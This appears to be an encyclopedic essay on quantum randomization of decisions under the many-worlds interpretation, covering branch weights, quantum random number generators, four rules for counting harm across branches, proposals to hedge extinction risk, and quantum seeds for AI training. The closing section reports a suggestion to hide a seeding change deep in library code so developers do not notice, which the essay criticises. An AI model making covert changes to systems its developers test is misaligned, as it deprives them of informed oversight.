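# Quantum randomization of decisions and the rules against causing harm

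## Many worlds, branch weights and four ways to count harm

Quantum randomization of a decision means letting the outcome of a quantum measurement settle which of several acts an agent performs. On most views of physics, this amounts to tossing a very good coin. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, however, every outcome occurs, each in its own world, or course of events, so an agent who follows the outcome performs every one of the acts in some world. Some writers find this useful because a risky choice settled by a quantum device need not go wrong in every world. Others worry that an agent might cause a harm in only some worlds and claim not to have broken the moral rule against causing it. Judging either idea requires a little physics and a decision about how to add up harm across worlds.

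### Everett's proposal

The American physicist Hugh Everett III proposed the interpretation in a doctoral dissertation published in 1957. *Everettian Interpretations of Quantum Mechanics* (Blackshaw and Franklin, 2026) recounts that Everett objected to the orthodox theory because it contained two incompatible processes. Between measurements, the quantum state, the mathematical object that describes a physical system, changes smoothly and deterministically according to the Schrödinger equation. At a measurement, it collapses at random onto a single outcome. Everett kept the smooth evolution and dropped the collapse. Observers and instruments are physical systems like any others, so a measurement merely correlates their states with the state of the thing they measure. The total state afterwards contains a term for each possible outcome, and in each term an observer has seen that outcome. Everett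 took all the terms to describe something real.

A branch is one of the effectively separate courses of events into which the quantum state divides. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Many-Worlds Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics* (2002, last revised June 2026) uses "world" in much the same sense, to mean the totality of macroscopic objects, such as stars, cities and people, in a definite state. The one universe contains a great many worlds, each with a single past and many futures. Saunders (2016) points out in *Chance in the Everett interpretation* that incompatible outcomes never happen in the same branch and that every observer lives inside one branch, so nobody ever sees two outcomes at once.

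Decoherence keeps the branches apart. Parts of a quantum state can interfere with one another like waves, and experiments on single particles show this interference. But light and air constantly scatter off a large object in a way that depends on where it is, and each collision carries some trace of its position into the surroundings. After a very short time, no local observation can detect interference between the object's alternative positions, and each alternative evolves as if the others were absent. Blackshaw and Franklin give an updated Schrödinger's cat as their example. A device measures a particle's spin and releases poison on one of the two results. Almost at once, the part of the state with a dead cat and the part with a live cat stop affecting each other. Decoherence needs no physics beyond the Schrödinger equation, but nobody can carry out the full calculation for a cat, and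 the moment of splitting is not exact, which is one reason the number of branches is ill defined. The step from "independent parts of a quantum state" to "worlds" also relies on the philosophical premise that whatever behaves like a cat is a cat, which critics reject.

### Weights and quantum bits

Branches differ in size. Each term in the quantum state carries a number, its amplitude α, and the weight of the branch is the squared amplitude:

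w = |α|²

The weights of all the branches add to 1, and when a branch splits again, its weight is divided among its successors. Some authors call the weight a "measure of existence", but a person in a branch of tiny weight feels just as solid as anyone else. In ordinary laboratory practice, the same number is treated as a probability, since the Born rule equates the probability of a quantum outcome with its squared amplitude.

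The simplest way to make two branches on purpose uses a beam splitter, a partly silvered mirror that lets some light through and reflects the rest. Galvão, de Lima and colleagues (2026), in *Quantum Random Number Generators*, describe the arrangement. A single photon meets a balanced beam splitter, with a detector waiting on each of the two exit paths. Its state afterwards is

ψ = (1/√2) × (photon on path 0) + (1/√2) × (photon on path 1)

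and each path has the squared amplitude (1/√2)² = 1/2. A click in one detector gives the bit 0 and a click in the other gives the bit 1. On a collapse view one of the detectors clicks, by chance. On many-worlds both do, in separate branches of weight 1/2 each, and the result is a quantum random bit. The physicist Sean Carroll, in an excerpt from a 2019 book printed as Literary Hub's *If You Existed in Multiple Universes*, mentions a telephone app that will do this for anybody. The user types in two options, pepperoni or sausage for instance, a photon meets a beam splitter in a Swiss laboratory, and the phone displays one option in each branch.

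Unequal weights are no harder to produce. *A Fast and Compact Quantum Random Number Generator* (Jennewein, Achleitner and colleagues, 2008) describes an early generator whose beam splitter sorts photons by polarization. Turning a polarizing foil in front of the splitter changes the ratio between the two outputs. A photon polarized at an angle θ to the horizontal leaves by the horizontal output with weight cos² θ, so 45° gives an even split and 60° gives 1/4. Drawing two fair bits and acting only if both are 1 also gives 1/4. Real devices deviate slightly from these ideal figures because detectors sometimes fire with no photon present and some photons get lost, so engineers have to process the raw bits to remove the bias.

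If every outcome happens, it is unclear what a branch's weight is a probability of, and philosophers of physics have argued over this for decades. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry offers a rule of conduct: we should care about our successor worlds in proportion to their measures of existence. Someone who follows it will act much like a believer in a single world who is weighing possible futures. David Deutsch and David Wallace have tried to derive such a rule from axioms of rational choice, and Saunders argues that squared amplitudes are chances because they do everything we ask of chances. Critics have answered the derivations with rival rules, including one that treats the branches as claimants to a fair distribution. So it remains an open question whether weights should guide moral judgments as well as predictions.

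### How many physicists accept it

Only a minority of physicists accept many-worlds, though more accept it than most of its rivals. *Nature* e-mailed over 15,000 researchers for a survey reported in *Physicists Can't Agree on What Quantum Mechanics Says about Reality*, which Scientific American reprinted in July 2025. Of the more than 1,100 who answered, 36% favoured the Copenhagen interpretation, the usual textbook approach, and 15% favoured many-worlds. Only 24% of all respondents thought their favourite was correct; the others regarded it as merely adequate or as a tool that is useful in some circumstances. A larger poll, reported in *Big Mysteries Survey* (Afshordi, Halper and colleagues, 2026), collected 1,675 responses between July and September 2025. It found 35.7% for Copenhagen and 11% for many-worlds, which came behind both "no opinion" and "other". This second poll was an open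 online questionnaire, and *Nature*'s respondents also chose whether to reply, so neither poll measures the whole profession.

Anyone who rejects the many-worlds interpretation can treat a quantum coin like any other fair coin. On that view, exactly one outcome will occur, and a device with a one-in-four chance of killing somebody should be judged like any other one-in-four risk of death. The special hopes and worries about quantum randomizing depend on the other outcomes being real.

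### Random, pseudorandom and merely unknown

They also depend on the randomness being quantum. Most of the "random" numbers in a computer come from a pseudorandom generator, an algorithm that stretches a short starting value, the seed, into a long sequence. Galvão and colleagues describe a toy generator with three bits of memory that starts from the seed 101, passes through seven states in a fixed order and returns to 101. A person who lacks the seed may be unable to guess the next bit of a serious generator, but the seed determines that bit, so if the seed is the same in every branch, the bit is too.

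The same holds for any fixed but unknown fact. For example, it is reasonable to assign a 50% probability to the claim that a digit of pi nobody has computed is odd, but that digit is either odd in every branch or odd in none.

Suppose one bomb under an empty-looking city block is wired to go off if that digit of pi is odd, and a second is wired to go off if a quantum random bit reads 1. An onlooker gives each explosion a probability of 1/2 and expects the same number of deaths from each. But the digit is the same in every branch, so the block survives in all of them or none, whereas with the quantum bit it is certain to survive in half the total branch weight and be destroyed in the other half. Proposals to use quantum randomness as a hedge depend on this difference. A hedge accepts a worse best case in exchange for a better worst case, and a quantum bit does this by ruling out both the block's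 survival in all branches and its destruction in all branches.

Some sources of randomness fall between classical and quantum. Galvão and colleagues class thermal noise in a circuit as classical because it reflects our ignorance of a state that already determines what happens next. On many-worlds, however, branching happens almost everywhere and almost constantly, and a chaotic process can magnify tiny differences between branches until they are large enough to observe. A coin tossed next year may well land differently in different branches, though nobody could say what weights those branches would have. A pseudorandom generator seeded with a quantum random number will also produce different sequences in different branches, even if every later step is deterministic.

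### What a rule against harm has to measure

A harm constraint forbids causing certain harms even when causing them would bring more good. McNaughton and Rawling (2011), in *Deontological ethics*, define constraints as moral restrictions that may require a person not to maximize the good. Under a constraint against killing the innocent, for example, I may not kill one person even if that is the only way to stop somebody else from killing two. Some moralists treat such constraints as absolute, while others allow breaking them when nothing else will avert a catastrophe.

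In the Literary Hub excerpt, Carroll suggests that extra worlds pose no problem for this kind of ethics, because if acts are right or wrong whatever their outcomes, more outcomes change nothing. This argument seems incomplete, because a constraint against *causing* harm cannot be applied until we know what an act causes. An act with a quantum trigger causes a death in one branch and no death in another, so the constraint needs a way to count harm across branches.

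Suppose an act leads to branches numbered 1 to n, where branch i has weight wᵢ and the act causes harm hᵢ in that branch, measured, say, in deaths. There are at least four possible rules for counting the harm.

The **weight-based rule** multiplies the harm in each branch by the branch's weight and adds the results:

H = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ

This is the ethical counterpart of caring about worlds in proportion to their measure, and Carroll recommends the same sum for well-being. The sum for harm always equals what someone who believes in only one world would call the expected harm.

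The **branch-counting rule** looks only at how many branches contain harm:

N = the number of branches with hᵢ > 0, or, as a share, N/n

Neither a branch's weight nor the severity of its harm matters, so a branch with one death counts the same as a branch with a million.

The **survival-conditioned rule** ignores branches without survivors and judges only the rest. If S is the set of branches with survivors, then

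H(S) = (sum of wᵢhᵢ over S) ÷ (sum of wᵢ over S)

The division rescales the remaining weights so that they add up to 1 again.

The **any-branch rule** has no sum in it. It forbids an act if hᵢ > 0 in any branch of non-zero weight.

The other rules each produce a number, and someone still has to decide how large a number is acceptable. If only zero is acceptable, the weight-based and branch-counting rules become equivalent to the any-branch rule, because a positive harm times a positive weight is never zero. They differ from it only for people who tolerate some risk of harm, as nearly everyone does. Because the world branches constantly, there is presumably some branch in which this morning's drive to work kills a pedestrian, so a strict any-branch rule would forbid the drive.

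### One death in a branch of weight 1/4

Consider a device that kills one person in a branch of weight 1/4 and does nothing otherwise.

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Weight-based | 1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 0 = 1/4 of a death |
| Branch-counting | 1 harmful branch, out of 2 or out of 4 |
| Survival-conditioned, if the victim must survive | 0 ÷ 3/4 = 0 |
| Survival-conditioned, if any survivor will do | 1/4 ÷ 1 = 1/4 of a death |
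| Any-branch | Forbidden |

Branch-counting has two entries because its result depends on how the device is built. A tilted polarizer produces two branches, half of which contain a death. Two fair bits produce four branches and lower that share to a quarter, although the victim's chance of dying is the same in both cases.

The survival-conditioned rule gives two answers because its definition doesn't specify who has to survive. If the victim must survive, the sum excludes the fatal branch and the device counts as harmless, even if that branch has a weight of 0.99. At weight 1 the rule gives no answer, because no branches remain and the formula divides by zero. If anyone's survival is enough, the sum includes the fatal branch, because other people are still alive in it, and the result matches the weight-based one.

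The reading that counts only the branches in which the victim survives comes from a thought experiment about people who use such a device on themselves and disregard the branches in which they are dead. Carroll rejects this reasoning and notes that it also ignores how everyone else feels about the death. That omission is hard to excuse when the victim is a bystander. The two readings agree again when the device kills everybody at once. The branch of weight 1/4 then has no survivors, so the extinction of humanity there counts for nothing on either reading.

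## Choosing policies by quantum coin so that humanity survives in some branches

Human extinction is the harm that proponents of quantum hedging most want to limit. In *Splitting the timeline as an extinction risk intervention* (2022), Nuño Sempere proposes settling some important decisions by quantum measurement, so that different branches follow different policies. A mistake that destroyed humanity in one branch might then not destroy it in the others. Sempere admits that the proposal doesn't change the chance of survival for a person in any given branch. It may only raise the chance that humanity survives in at least one branch.

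### Which decisions to randomize

Using a quantum bit to choose the colour of a house splits the world but does nothing for survival. An asteroid that kills everyone in the branch with the blue house also kills everyone in the branch with the white one. The fates of the two branches are almost perfectly correlated, and a split helps only if it reduces that correlation. Sempere doubts that small differences grow by themselves into ones that matter for extinction, and so wants to randomize events that are already large.

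One way is to add quantum randomness to many decisions and hope that some of it matters. For example, Elon Musk once asked his Twitter followers whether to sell a large block of stock, and a quantum bit could have decided instead. Public services such as random.org could supply quantum random numbers, and cryptocurrency contracts could use them too. Sempere guesses that such projects might need less than $10 million of seed money. The other way is to randomize a decision that bears on a known danger. Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, might roll a quantum die to decide whether to invest in the AI company OpenAI. Donor lotteries, in which people pool their donations and the winner decides where all the money goes, could also be randomized this way, and other writers have extended the idea to the random seeds of AI systems. Sempere suspects that targeted randomizing gives less protection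 against unforeseen dangers.

ESPR may already have tried this on a small scale. Sempere reports that it used quantum randomness to decide whether to admit some students, probably in 2019, but doesn't say how many places were involved. EA Forum's *European Summer Program on Rationality* describes ESPR as a summer workshop for mathematically talented students, including gold medallists from the International Mathematical Olympiad. By the proposal's own standard, a place at a summer workshop looks like a rather small event, unless one of the students goes on to do something unusually important.

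The post *Taking different actions in different manyworlds timelines* applies the idea to charity. A donor who can't choose among several groups working on AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) would normally divide the money. The post suggests giving the full sum to one group, chosen by a quantum random number, so that each group gets everything in some branches. A reader replied that the donor must follow through whatever the result. A donor who backs out after an unwelcome result funds only their favourite group, and only in some branches.

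### What a split buys

Take two branches of weight 1/2 each, and let r be our probability that humanity dies out in a given branch. Suppose for now that r expresses ignorance, so that whether humanity survives in each branch is a fixed but unknown fact. Humanity then dies out in both branches with probability r² if the two outcomes are independent, and with probability r if they are always the same.

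The correlation c covers the cases in between. For an event of probability r, the variance is r(1 − r). The covariance of the two extinctions is P(both die) − r², and c is the covariance divided by the variance. Rearranging gives

P(both die) = r² + c·r(1 − r)

P(at least one survives) = 1 − (r² + c·r(1 − r))

Let W be the surviving weight, which is 1, 1/2 or 0. Each branch contributes 1/2 × (1 − r) to its expected value, so the expected surviving weight is 1 − r, whatever c may be. Its variance does depend on c:

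Var(W) = r(1 − r)(1 + c)/2

For r = 1/2, the results are as follows.

| Correlation c | At least one survives | Both survive | Expected W | Variance of W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 1/2 | 62.5% | 37.5% | 1/2 | 3/16 |
| 0 | 75% | 25% | 1/2 | 1/8 |
| −1 | 100% | 0% | 1/2 | 0 |

Sempere's example, a rise from 50% to 75%, assumes c = 0. A correlation of −1 means whatever dooms one branch saves the other. In every case, the chance that somebody survives rises by as much as the chance that everybody survives falls. An investor who splits money between two shares makes a similar trade, giving up some chance of a very good year to avoid a very bad one.

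Sempere would split many times rather than once. With ten independent branches and r = 1/2, the chance that all of them die is 1/1024. But correlation between branches limits how much splitting helps. Suppose a common cause settles every branch's fate together with probability c, and the fates are otherwise independent. With c = 1/2, the chance that all ten branches die is just over 25%, and more splits cannot bring it below 25%.

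### Valuing survivors across branches

Whether lower variance is better depends on how we value surviving weight. If value is proportional to surviving weight, v(W) = W, the expected value is 1/2 in every row of the table and the hedge gains nothing. The same result follows from the rule of conduct in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, which is to care about successor worlds in proportion to their measures.

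The hedge gains only if v is concave, meaning that each extra bit of surviving weight adds less value than the one before. Take v(W) = √W. Without a split, the expected value is 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 0 = 0.5. With an independent split it is

1/4 × √1 + 1/2 × √(1/2) + 1/4 × √0 ≈ 0.604

For c = 1/2 the figure is about 0.552, and for c = −1 it is about 0.707. A convex function reverses the result. With v(W) = W², an independent split lowers the expected value from 0.5 to 0.375.

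One commenter on Sempere's proposal used the *Mona Lisa* to illustrate why someone's values might be concave. If the mere existence of something is good, a perfect duplicate might be worth less than the original. A reply gave the example of somebody whose whole family is in danger, who may care at least a little about making sure that one member survives, as well as about how many do. The post on charity likewise assumes that a second utopia is good but adds less than the first. However, the people in a second surviving branch get just as much out of their lives whether or not a first one exists, so a concave function discounts them for something that makes no difference to them.

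*Inequality Penalty* recounts an exchange between Sean Carroll and the philosopher Lara Buchak, who asked Carroll to imagine a hundred possible future selves. Buchak asked whether it is better to give each of them $1 million, or to give 98 of them $1 million, one nothing and one $20 million. Buchak thinks that an agent may reasonably give extra weight to the worst-off possible self, and points out that only one of the hundred will be actual. Carroll then realized that all of them would be actual if a quantum device made the choice, and wondered whether this changed the ethics. Carroll later decided that it didn't, because the right analysis for probabilities, whatever it is, also applies to branches.

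If Carroll is right, the hedge is worthless even to a risk-averse person, because the certain survival of half the weight is exactly as good as a 50% chance that all of it survives. So anyone who wants the hedge has to think that many-worlds makes a moral difference in the hedge's favour. *Inequality Penalty* points out that a person who dislikes inequality might object to any quantum coin that favours one version of somebody over another. Such a person should also dislike the hedge, because it replaces a fate shared by all branches with very unequal ones.

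Other branches also pose a problem for concave value. On many-worlds, histories that split from ours long ago also contain people, some of whom will survive whatever we do. Suppose the surviving weight elsewhere is 99 times the weight of our branch. With v = √(99 + W), the curve is almost straight over the small range we can affect, so an independent split gains only about 0.03% of the value of our survival, compared with about 10% if nobody survived elsewhere.

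Losing our whole branch also matters less on this view, since it removes 1 unit of value if nobody else exists but about 0.05 if the others do. *Ethics in Many Worlds* lists the thought that safe branches elsewhere should make us care less about extinction among several that it calls mostly "muddled". But the thought makes sense if value is concave, and people devoted to preventing extinction probably wouldn't welcome it.

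### Two arithmetical facts and a coin

So far r has stood for ignorance of a fixed fact. EA Forum user gavento objected that Sempere's argument seemed to assume two kinds of randomness, one quantum and one not. In a quantum world, gavento argued, an event either depends on quantum noise or is practically determined. If extinction depends on noise, the world will split further and some branches will escape. If it is determined, its probability is already 0 or 1. Someone replied that one of the two kinds can be our ignorance of what is determined.

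gavento accepted this as a possible reading and built a toy model for it. Fix two numbers A and B, each a million bits long, taken for instance from the opening digits of pi and e. Nobody knows whether either number is the product of exactly two primes. Now toss a quantum coin. On heads, humanity dies if A is such a product; on tails, it dies if B is. Compare this with a rule under which humanity dies in every branch if A is such a product.

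If p is the probability that a number of this size has exactly two prime factors, everyone dies in every branch with probability p under the single rule and p² under the coin. By the usual estimate for the density of such numbers, p is about 1 in 50,000, so p² is about 1 in 2.5 billion. The expected weight of surviving branches is 1 − p in both cases. gavento leaned towards agreeing that the coin makes it more likely that some branch survives, but only in a world with no other branching, which seems unrealistic.

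### The 98% example, read twice

Another commenter gave an example closer to real policy. Suppose we think two hypotheses about faster investment in AI are equally likely. Under the first, investing faster brings a 98% chance of catastrophe and holding back brings none. Under the second, holding back brings the 98% chance and investing faster brings none. We could follow one policy in every branch, perhaps chosen by a digit of pi, or use a quantum coin so that each policy is followed in branches with half the total weight.

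The chance of catastrophe is 49% either way. The remaining figures depend on what the 98% means. If it reflects uncertainty about a fixed fact, there is a 98% chance that the wrong policy destroys every branch that adopts it and a 2% chance that it destroys none of them. If it is a branch weight, the wrong policy is certain to destroy 98% of the branches that adopt it, by weight, and to spare the other 2%. The table gives the figure for a single policy first and for the quantum coin second.

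| | 98% as ignorance | 98% as branch weight |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that at least 40% of the weight survives | 51% → 100% | 50% → 100% |
| Chance that at least 40% of the weight dies | 49% → 98% | 50% → 100% |
| Chance that some weight survives | 51% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
| Expected surviving weight | 51% → 51% | 51% → 51% |
| Expected value with v = √W | 0.51 → 0.71 | 0.57 → 0.71 |

The commenter's figures were 50% to 100% for survival and 48% to 99% for catastrophe. The survival figures fit the branch-weight reading, but the catastrophe figures fit neither reading exactly. This mistake is easy to make because a single percentage can express either kind of uncertainty, and the difference rarely matters in everyday life.

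The case for the coin depends heavily on how the 98% is read. If it represents ignorance, the coin turns an even chance of total extinction into a guarantee of survivors. If it is branch weight, there are survivors with or without the coin, and the coin only changes how many. The square-root valuer still gains from the coin on the second reading, but less.

### Whether some branch survives anyway

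Sempere later prefaced the proposal with a note that begins "No longer as excited" and quotes two comments from the discussion. In one of them, the commenter with the 98% example calls it "astronomically unlikely" that a deliberate split would make the difference between one surviving branch and none. There are so many branches that some very probably survive anyway. Even if we doubt this, our uncertainty about the number of survivors is so wide that one more split would hardly ever determine whether any branch survives.

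A separate debate, *A person does not need to understand quantum physics to contribute*, shows how strong a claim it is that humanity survives in no branch. One participant had suggested that AI research might kill everyone in every future branch. Another replied with an example about computer memory. If a cosmic ray flips a given bit with probability 10⁻¹², and a calculation fails only if 200 bits flip together, the failure has probability 10⁻²⁴⁰⁰. Nobody will ever see it, but it happens in some branches. The Earth is much less orderly than an error-corrected computer, so the second participant thought it overwhelmingly likely that humanity survives in some branch.

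The first participant conceded that the example was poor but maintained that a possible future is different from a future branch. Our hope may rest on ignorance, they suggested, because some process already under way might save nearly every branch without our being able to see it yet. The second participant agreed that this kind of uncertainty outweighs quantum uncertainty about how AI will turn out.

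This debate rules out the version of the hedge in which all that matters is that some branch survives, with v(W) = 1 for any W above zero, because some branch will almost certainly survive without the hedge. For someone who values surviving weight by its square root, however, a weight of 10⁻²⁴⁰⁰ has a value of only 10⁻¹²⁰⁰, which is still negligible. Sempere's proposal therefore needs restating in terms of a substantial surviving weight, such as the 40% threshold in the commenter's example.

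A commenter in the thread agreed that this was the strongest objection and tried to answer it by suggesting that branches in which quantum noise alone prevents a catastrophe might be very strange as well as rare. The commenter imagined one in which the first few researchers to work out how to build a dangerous AI all die of aneurysms, and the world then notices and sets up a government to ban the research.

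### What ordinary noise already does

The second comment that changed Sempere's mind, by gavento, was about how much quantum noise already alters history. If it alters history a lot, branches already differ without anyone using a quantum coin to choose policies.

Albrecht and Phillips (2012), in *Origin of probabilities and their application to the multiverse*, estimate how fast quantum uncertainty grows in everyday matter. They treat a gas as a set of colliding balls. Quantum mechanics leaves the point of contact between two balls slightly uncertain, and their curved surfaces magnify the uncertainty at each collision. For billiard balls a metre apart, each collision multiplies the uncertainty by about 70, so after eight collisions it is large enough to determine which ball gets hit next. This takes about 25 collisions for bumper cars, while in air and water quantum uncertainty dominates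 from the first collision.

Albrecht and Phillips then apply this noise to a coin toss. Molecules jostling in the water around nerve cells make the timing of a nerve signal uncertain by about a millisecond. For a hand moving at 5 metres per second, this changes the coin's rotation by about half a turn, which is enough to make heads or tails a quantum outcome. They call this a plausibility argument and acknowledge that it leaves things out. If it is even roughly right, someone who wants to split the world could toss an ordinary coin instead of using a beam splitter, and the "classical" coin in many thought experiments is already a quantum one.

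gavento made similar guesses about human life. Noise in the brain might produce differences that other people could notice within weeks, and change some crucial decisions within years. The comment that Sempere quotes is about conception. The shuffling of DNA when egg and sperm cells form depends on single molecules, so different branches soon contain genetically different people, and their societies should diverge substantially within a few hundred years at most. gavento presented these timescales as intuitions.

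A participant in another online debate estimated the size of such effects. Suppose a safety researcher, now aged 35, lowers the chance of an AI takeover by one in 10 billion. Whether the researcher was ever born may have depended on a single quantum bit 35 years ago, so one bit, early enough, could shift the surviving weight by about one part in 10 billion. Even ten years ago, a few bits might have spared the researcher an illness and added a week of work, which on the same assumptions would shift the weight by about one part in 10 trillion. The opponent in that debate agreed that early bits matter far more than late ones, but guessed that a world on course for disaster might now need more than 75 well-placed bit flips to save it, which would put the surviving weight below 2⁻⁷⁵, or about 3 × 10⁻²³.

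Defenders of the hedge reply that some catastrophes may resemble the Industrial Revolution, in that many different histories could have led to them. A different exam result or conversation would not have prevented the Industrial Revolution. If misaligned AI is a danger of this kind, noise can produce very different people across branches and still leave their fates closely correlated.

Both sides may have a point, since they are partly discussing different things. Uncertainty due to noise is already spread over the branches, so a quantum coin adds nothing there. It can only hedge against uncertainty about fixed facts, such as which of two policies is fatal, and only if the decision-makers would otherwise choose the same policy in nearly every branch. One commenter doubted even this, arguing that if a question is open enough for people to consider tossing a coin, they will probably decide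 it differently in different branches anyway. The reply was that the closer a decision is, the less time quantum events have to sway it. Deliberate randomizing may therefore be of some use, but nobody in these discussions has shown how much.

### The price of a worse decision

Sempere also notes that people often know which option is best, in which case randomizing will make things worse on average. Suppose that exactly one of two policies is fatal and we are 80% confident that policy A is the safe one. Following A in every branch gives an expected surviving weight of 0.8, while an even quantum coin gives 0.5. For someone with linear values, using the coin means losing more than a third of the expected survivors.

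The square-root valuer also prefers A everywhere to an even coin, because √0.5 ≈ 0.71 is less than 0.8. But an uneven coin does better than both. If q is our confidence in A and x is the weight that follows A, the expected value is

q√x + (1 − q)√(1 − x)

and it is highest when x/(1 − x) = (q/(1 − q))². For q = 0.8, this puts about 94% of the weight on A and 6% on B. The expected value rises from 0.8 to about 0.825, while the expected surviving weight falls from 0.8 to about 0.765. Even people with strongly concave values should therefore toss an even coin only if they really can't tell the options apart. The uneven coin also costs about 3.5% of the total weight in expected survivors, a high price for a hedge whose benefits depend on one interpretation of quantum mechanics. Sempere accepts the risk that many-worlds is false, as long as the money lost is limited.

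### Making catastrophe certain somewhere

A hedge that guarantees survivors in some branches also guarantees, or nearly guarantees, a catastrophe in others. The commenter with the 98% example reasoned that if it is good in itself for a good thing to exist at all, then it seems bad in itself for a terrible thing to exist at all.

The symmetry can cancel the gain completely. Suppose surviving weight W has value √W and dead weight has the equally concave disvalue √(1 − W). With two equal branches, a split only makes it likelier that one lives and one dies, an outcome whose total value is √(1/2) − √(1/2) = 0. The expected total is 1 − 2r whatever the correlation, so the hedge is worth nothing. A person would favour it only if they cared more about having some survivors than about avoiding the destruction of some branch.

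Perhaps many people are. An empty Earth contains nobody to suffer, and one might see extinction more as an absence of good things than as the presence of a bad one. This defence fails for catastrophes that leave people alive and suffering. Sempere says that the proposal largely neglects disasters other than extinction.

### If travellers could cross between branches

Another version of the argument assumes that people might one day travel between branches, rather than that values are concave. In its thought experiment, there are ten identical universes, and in each you are tied to a track with a trolley approaching. Button A has a 10% chance of stopping the trolley in all ten universes and otherwise does nothing. Button B uses a quantum random number and is certain to stop the trolley in exactly one. Either button saves one life on average.

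Now suppose that you are a surgeon able to revive your own copies, and that with probability p somebody can build a machine for crossing between universes. After button B, there is always one survivor to visit the other nine. The expected number of lives saved is

(1 − p) × 1 + p × 10 = 1 + 9p

After button A, the value is still 1, because a failure leaves nobody to carry out the rescue. If B's downside exceeds A's by C, measured in lives, B is worth pressing when C is less than 9p. In the extinction case, the surgeon corresponds to a surviving civilization that repopulates the others.

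Travel between branches makes value concave because even a few survivors could save everyone else. Nothing in ordinary quantum mechanics permits such travel, so the argument relies on unknown physics and a non-zero p. One objection is that some branch would survive anyway, and its rescuers would come whichever button we pressed. A commenter also remarked that if such travel were possible, we might expect visitors already. The argument comes with the caveat that a more varied set of branches may include a new worst one, which should worry anyone mainly concerned with suffering.

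### The hedge under the four harm rules

Suppose a government must adopt one of two policies. Exactly one would kill all 8 billion people, and the evidence about which one is evenly balanced. The government tosses a quantum coin, which creates two equal branches. It can ignore the result and follow the same policy in both branches, or let the coin decide.

| Rule | Same policy in both branches | Policy chosen by the coin |
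|---|---|---|
| Weight-based | 0 or 8 billion deaths, 4 billion on average | 4 billion deaths |
| Branch-counting | 0 or 2 harmful branches out of 2 | 1 harmful branch out of 2 |
| Survival-conditioned | 0, or no answer | 0 |
| Any-branch | Permitted only if the policy is the safe one | Forbidden |

The weight-based rule gives the same average for both options, but adding a limit on acceptable harm can make it favor one of them. Under a limit of 1 billion deaths, using the coin is certain to break the rule, while a single policy has an even chance of keeping it. Under a limit of 5 billion, using the coin is certain to comply, while a single policy may not. Nothing in the rule favors either limit, so the rule alone doesn't support the hedge.

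Branch-counting agrees here because the two branches have equal weight. It would give the same result even if a biased coin gave one policy 99% of the weight.

The survival-conditioned rule always permits choosing by quantum coin, but it would also permit a government that knew which policy was fatal to give that policy 99% of the weight. The rule's approval is therefore weak evidence that a choice is acceptable.

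Under the any-branch rule, an official who wants the best chance of complying will, oddly, stake humanity's survival in every branch on one policy, because the coin is certain to violate the rule while a single policy has an even chance of complying. In *Why the Many-Worlds Interpretation May Not Have Significant Ethical Implications*, Magnus Vinding criticizes similar caution, arguing that extreme care to avoid a bad outcome in any branch can make other efforts less effective and so lead to more suffering over a larger measure of branches. He recommends minimizing expected suffering whether there is one world or many, and by that standard the coin and the single policy are equal.

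A harm constraint applies to the harm an agent causes, so the source of the danger matters too. If an asteroid is approaching and the two policies are incompatible plans for deflecting it, the asteroid kills people in the branch where the plan fails, and the constraint gives little reason to reject the coin. If the policies are themselves the danger, the government causes the deaths. Carroll said that none of the future selves in the money gamble could complain, because they had made the choice themselves. A government choosing for 8 billion people can't say that. It can point out that each of them runs the same 50% risk under either option. But if it lets the coin decide, it knows beforehand that everyone in one of the two branches will die, whereas it can still hope to kill nobody if it follows one policy everywhere.

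## Quantum random seeds in AI systems as insurance against misalignment

Developers of AI systems already use random numbers whenever they train a model, so they could split the world just by changing the source of those numbers. In 2023 a user called goedelpilled proposed this on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, in *Everett Insurance as a Misalignment Backup*. The user was concerned that a misaligned AI system might wipe out humanity in every branch. If quantum random numbers seeded the large systems, different branches would get slightly different systems, and some might be safe. A second LessWrong post, *Ontological uncertainty and diversifying our quantum portfolio*, also favours true random number generators over pseudorandom ones as a way to make branches differ.

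### The mechanism and its price

A large language model is a neural network that computes with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training adjusts the parameters to fit many examples, and inference is the use of the trained model to produce answers. goedelpilled proposes starting with dropout, a training technique that sets a random selection of the numbers passing through the network to zero. A pseudorandom generator normally makes the selection. Instead, a developer would fetch a number from an online quantum generator, scramble it with a hash function and use the result to seed dropout in PyTorch, a popular machine-learning library. Different seeds would zero different numbers, so the trained parameters would differ between branches. Later versions might also seed inference, or read from a quantum device inside the computer.

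Customers want AI systems to behave predictably, and goedelpilled accepts that extra variation could reduce trust in the systems. The suggested remedy is a hash that keeps behaviour similar for the vast majority of seeds and changes it substantially for a few. For example, a developer could draw a quantum number from 0 to 999 and keep the usual seed unless the draw is 0. Branches with 0.999 of the weight would then run the default system, and the remaining 0.001 would run a system with a different seed.

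goedelpilled gives many-worlds a credence of only 5% but argues that the insurance is worth buying anyway, because it costs so little and might save so much. The quantum generators on offer charged about half a cent per request. One request would cover a whole training run, since a pseudorandom generator can stretch a single quantum seed as far as necessary. A fresh request for every answer would be dearer, at $5 million a day for a billion answers. goedelpilled also couldn't tell whether two requests made at the same moment would return the same number. That hardly matters here, because the shared number would still differ between branches.

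The main drawback goedelpilled sees is that believers in many-worlds might neglect other work on alignment. The post therefore suggests putting the change deep in library code, where few people would notice it. This seems a bad idea, because developers would be taking a gamble they hadn't chosen, on systems that might differ from the ones they had tested.

The post also lists an objection gavento raised with Sempere, that quantum noise may already make the branches differ enough. goedelpilled replies that nobody knows how much the noise affects human decisions, and that computers are largely deterministic because cosmic rays seldom flip a bit and rounding hides most of the variation that does occur. A commenter answered that much older quantum events could still have changed when somebody starts a training run.

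### Where a seed could enter a current model

Most current large language models do not use dropout, so seeding it with quantum random numbers would change nothing in them. Dropout stops a network from memorizing examples that it sees repeatedly, but developers of large models usually train on each piece of text only once. Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025), in *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, note that large models omit dropout for this reason. They also trained smaller models with varying amounts of dropout, and those trained with none did best on tests of grammar, question answering and inference. *Dropout-GRPO* (2026) also describes dropout as out of favour, though it uses the technique in later training as a source of randomness that researchers can replay from a stored seed.

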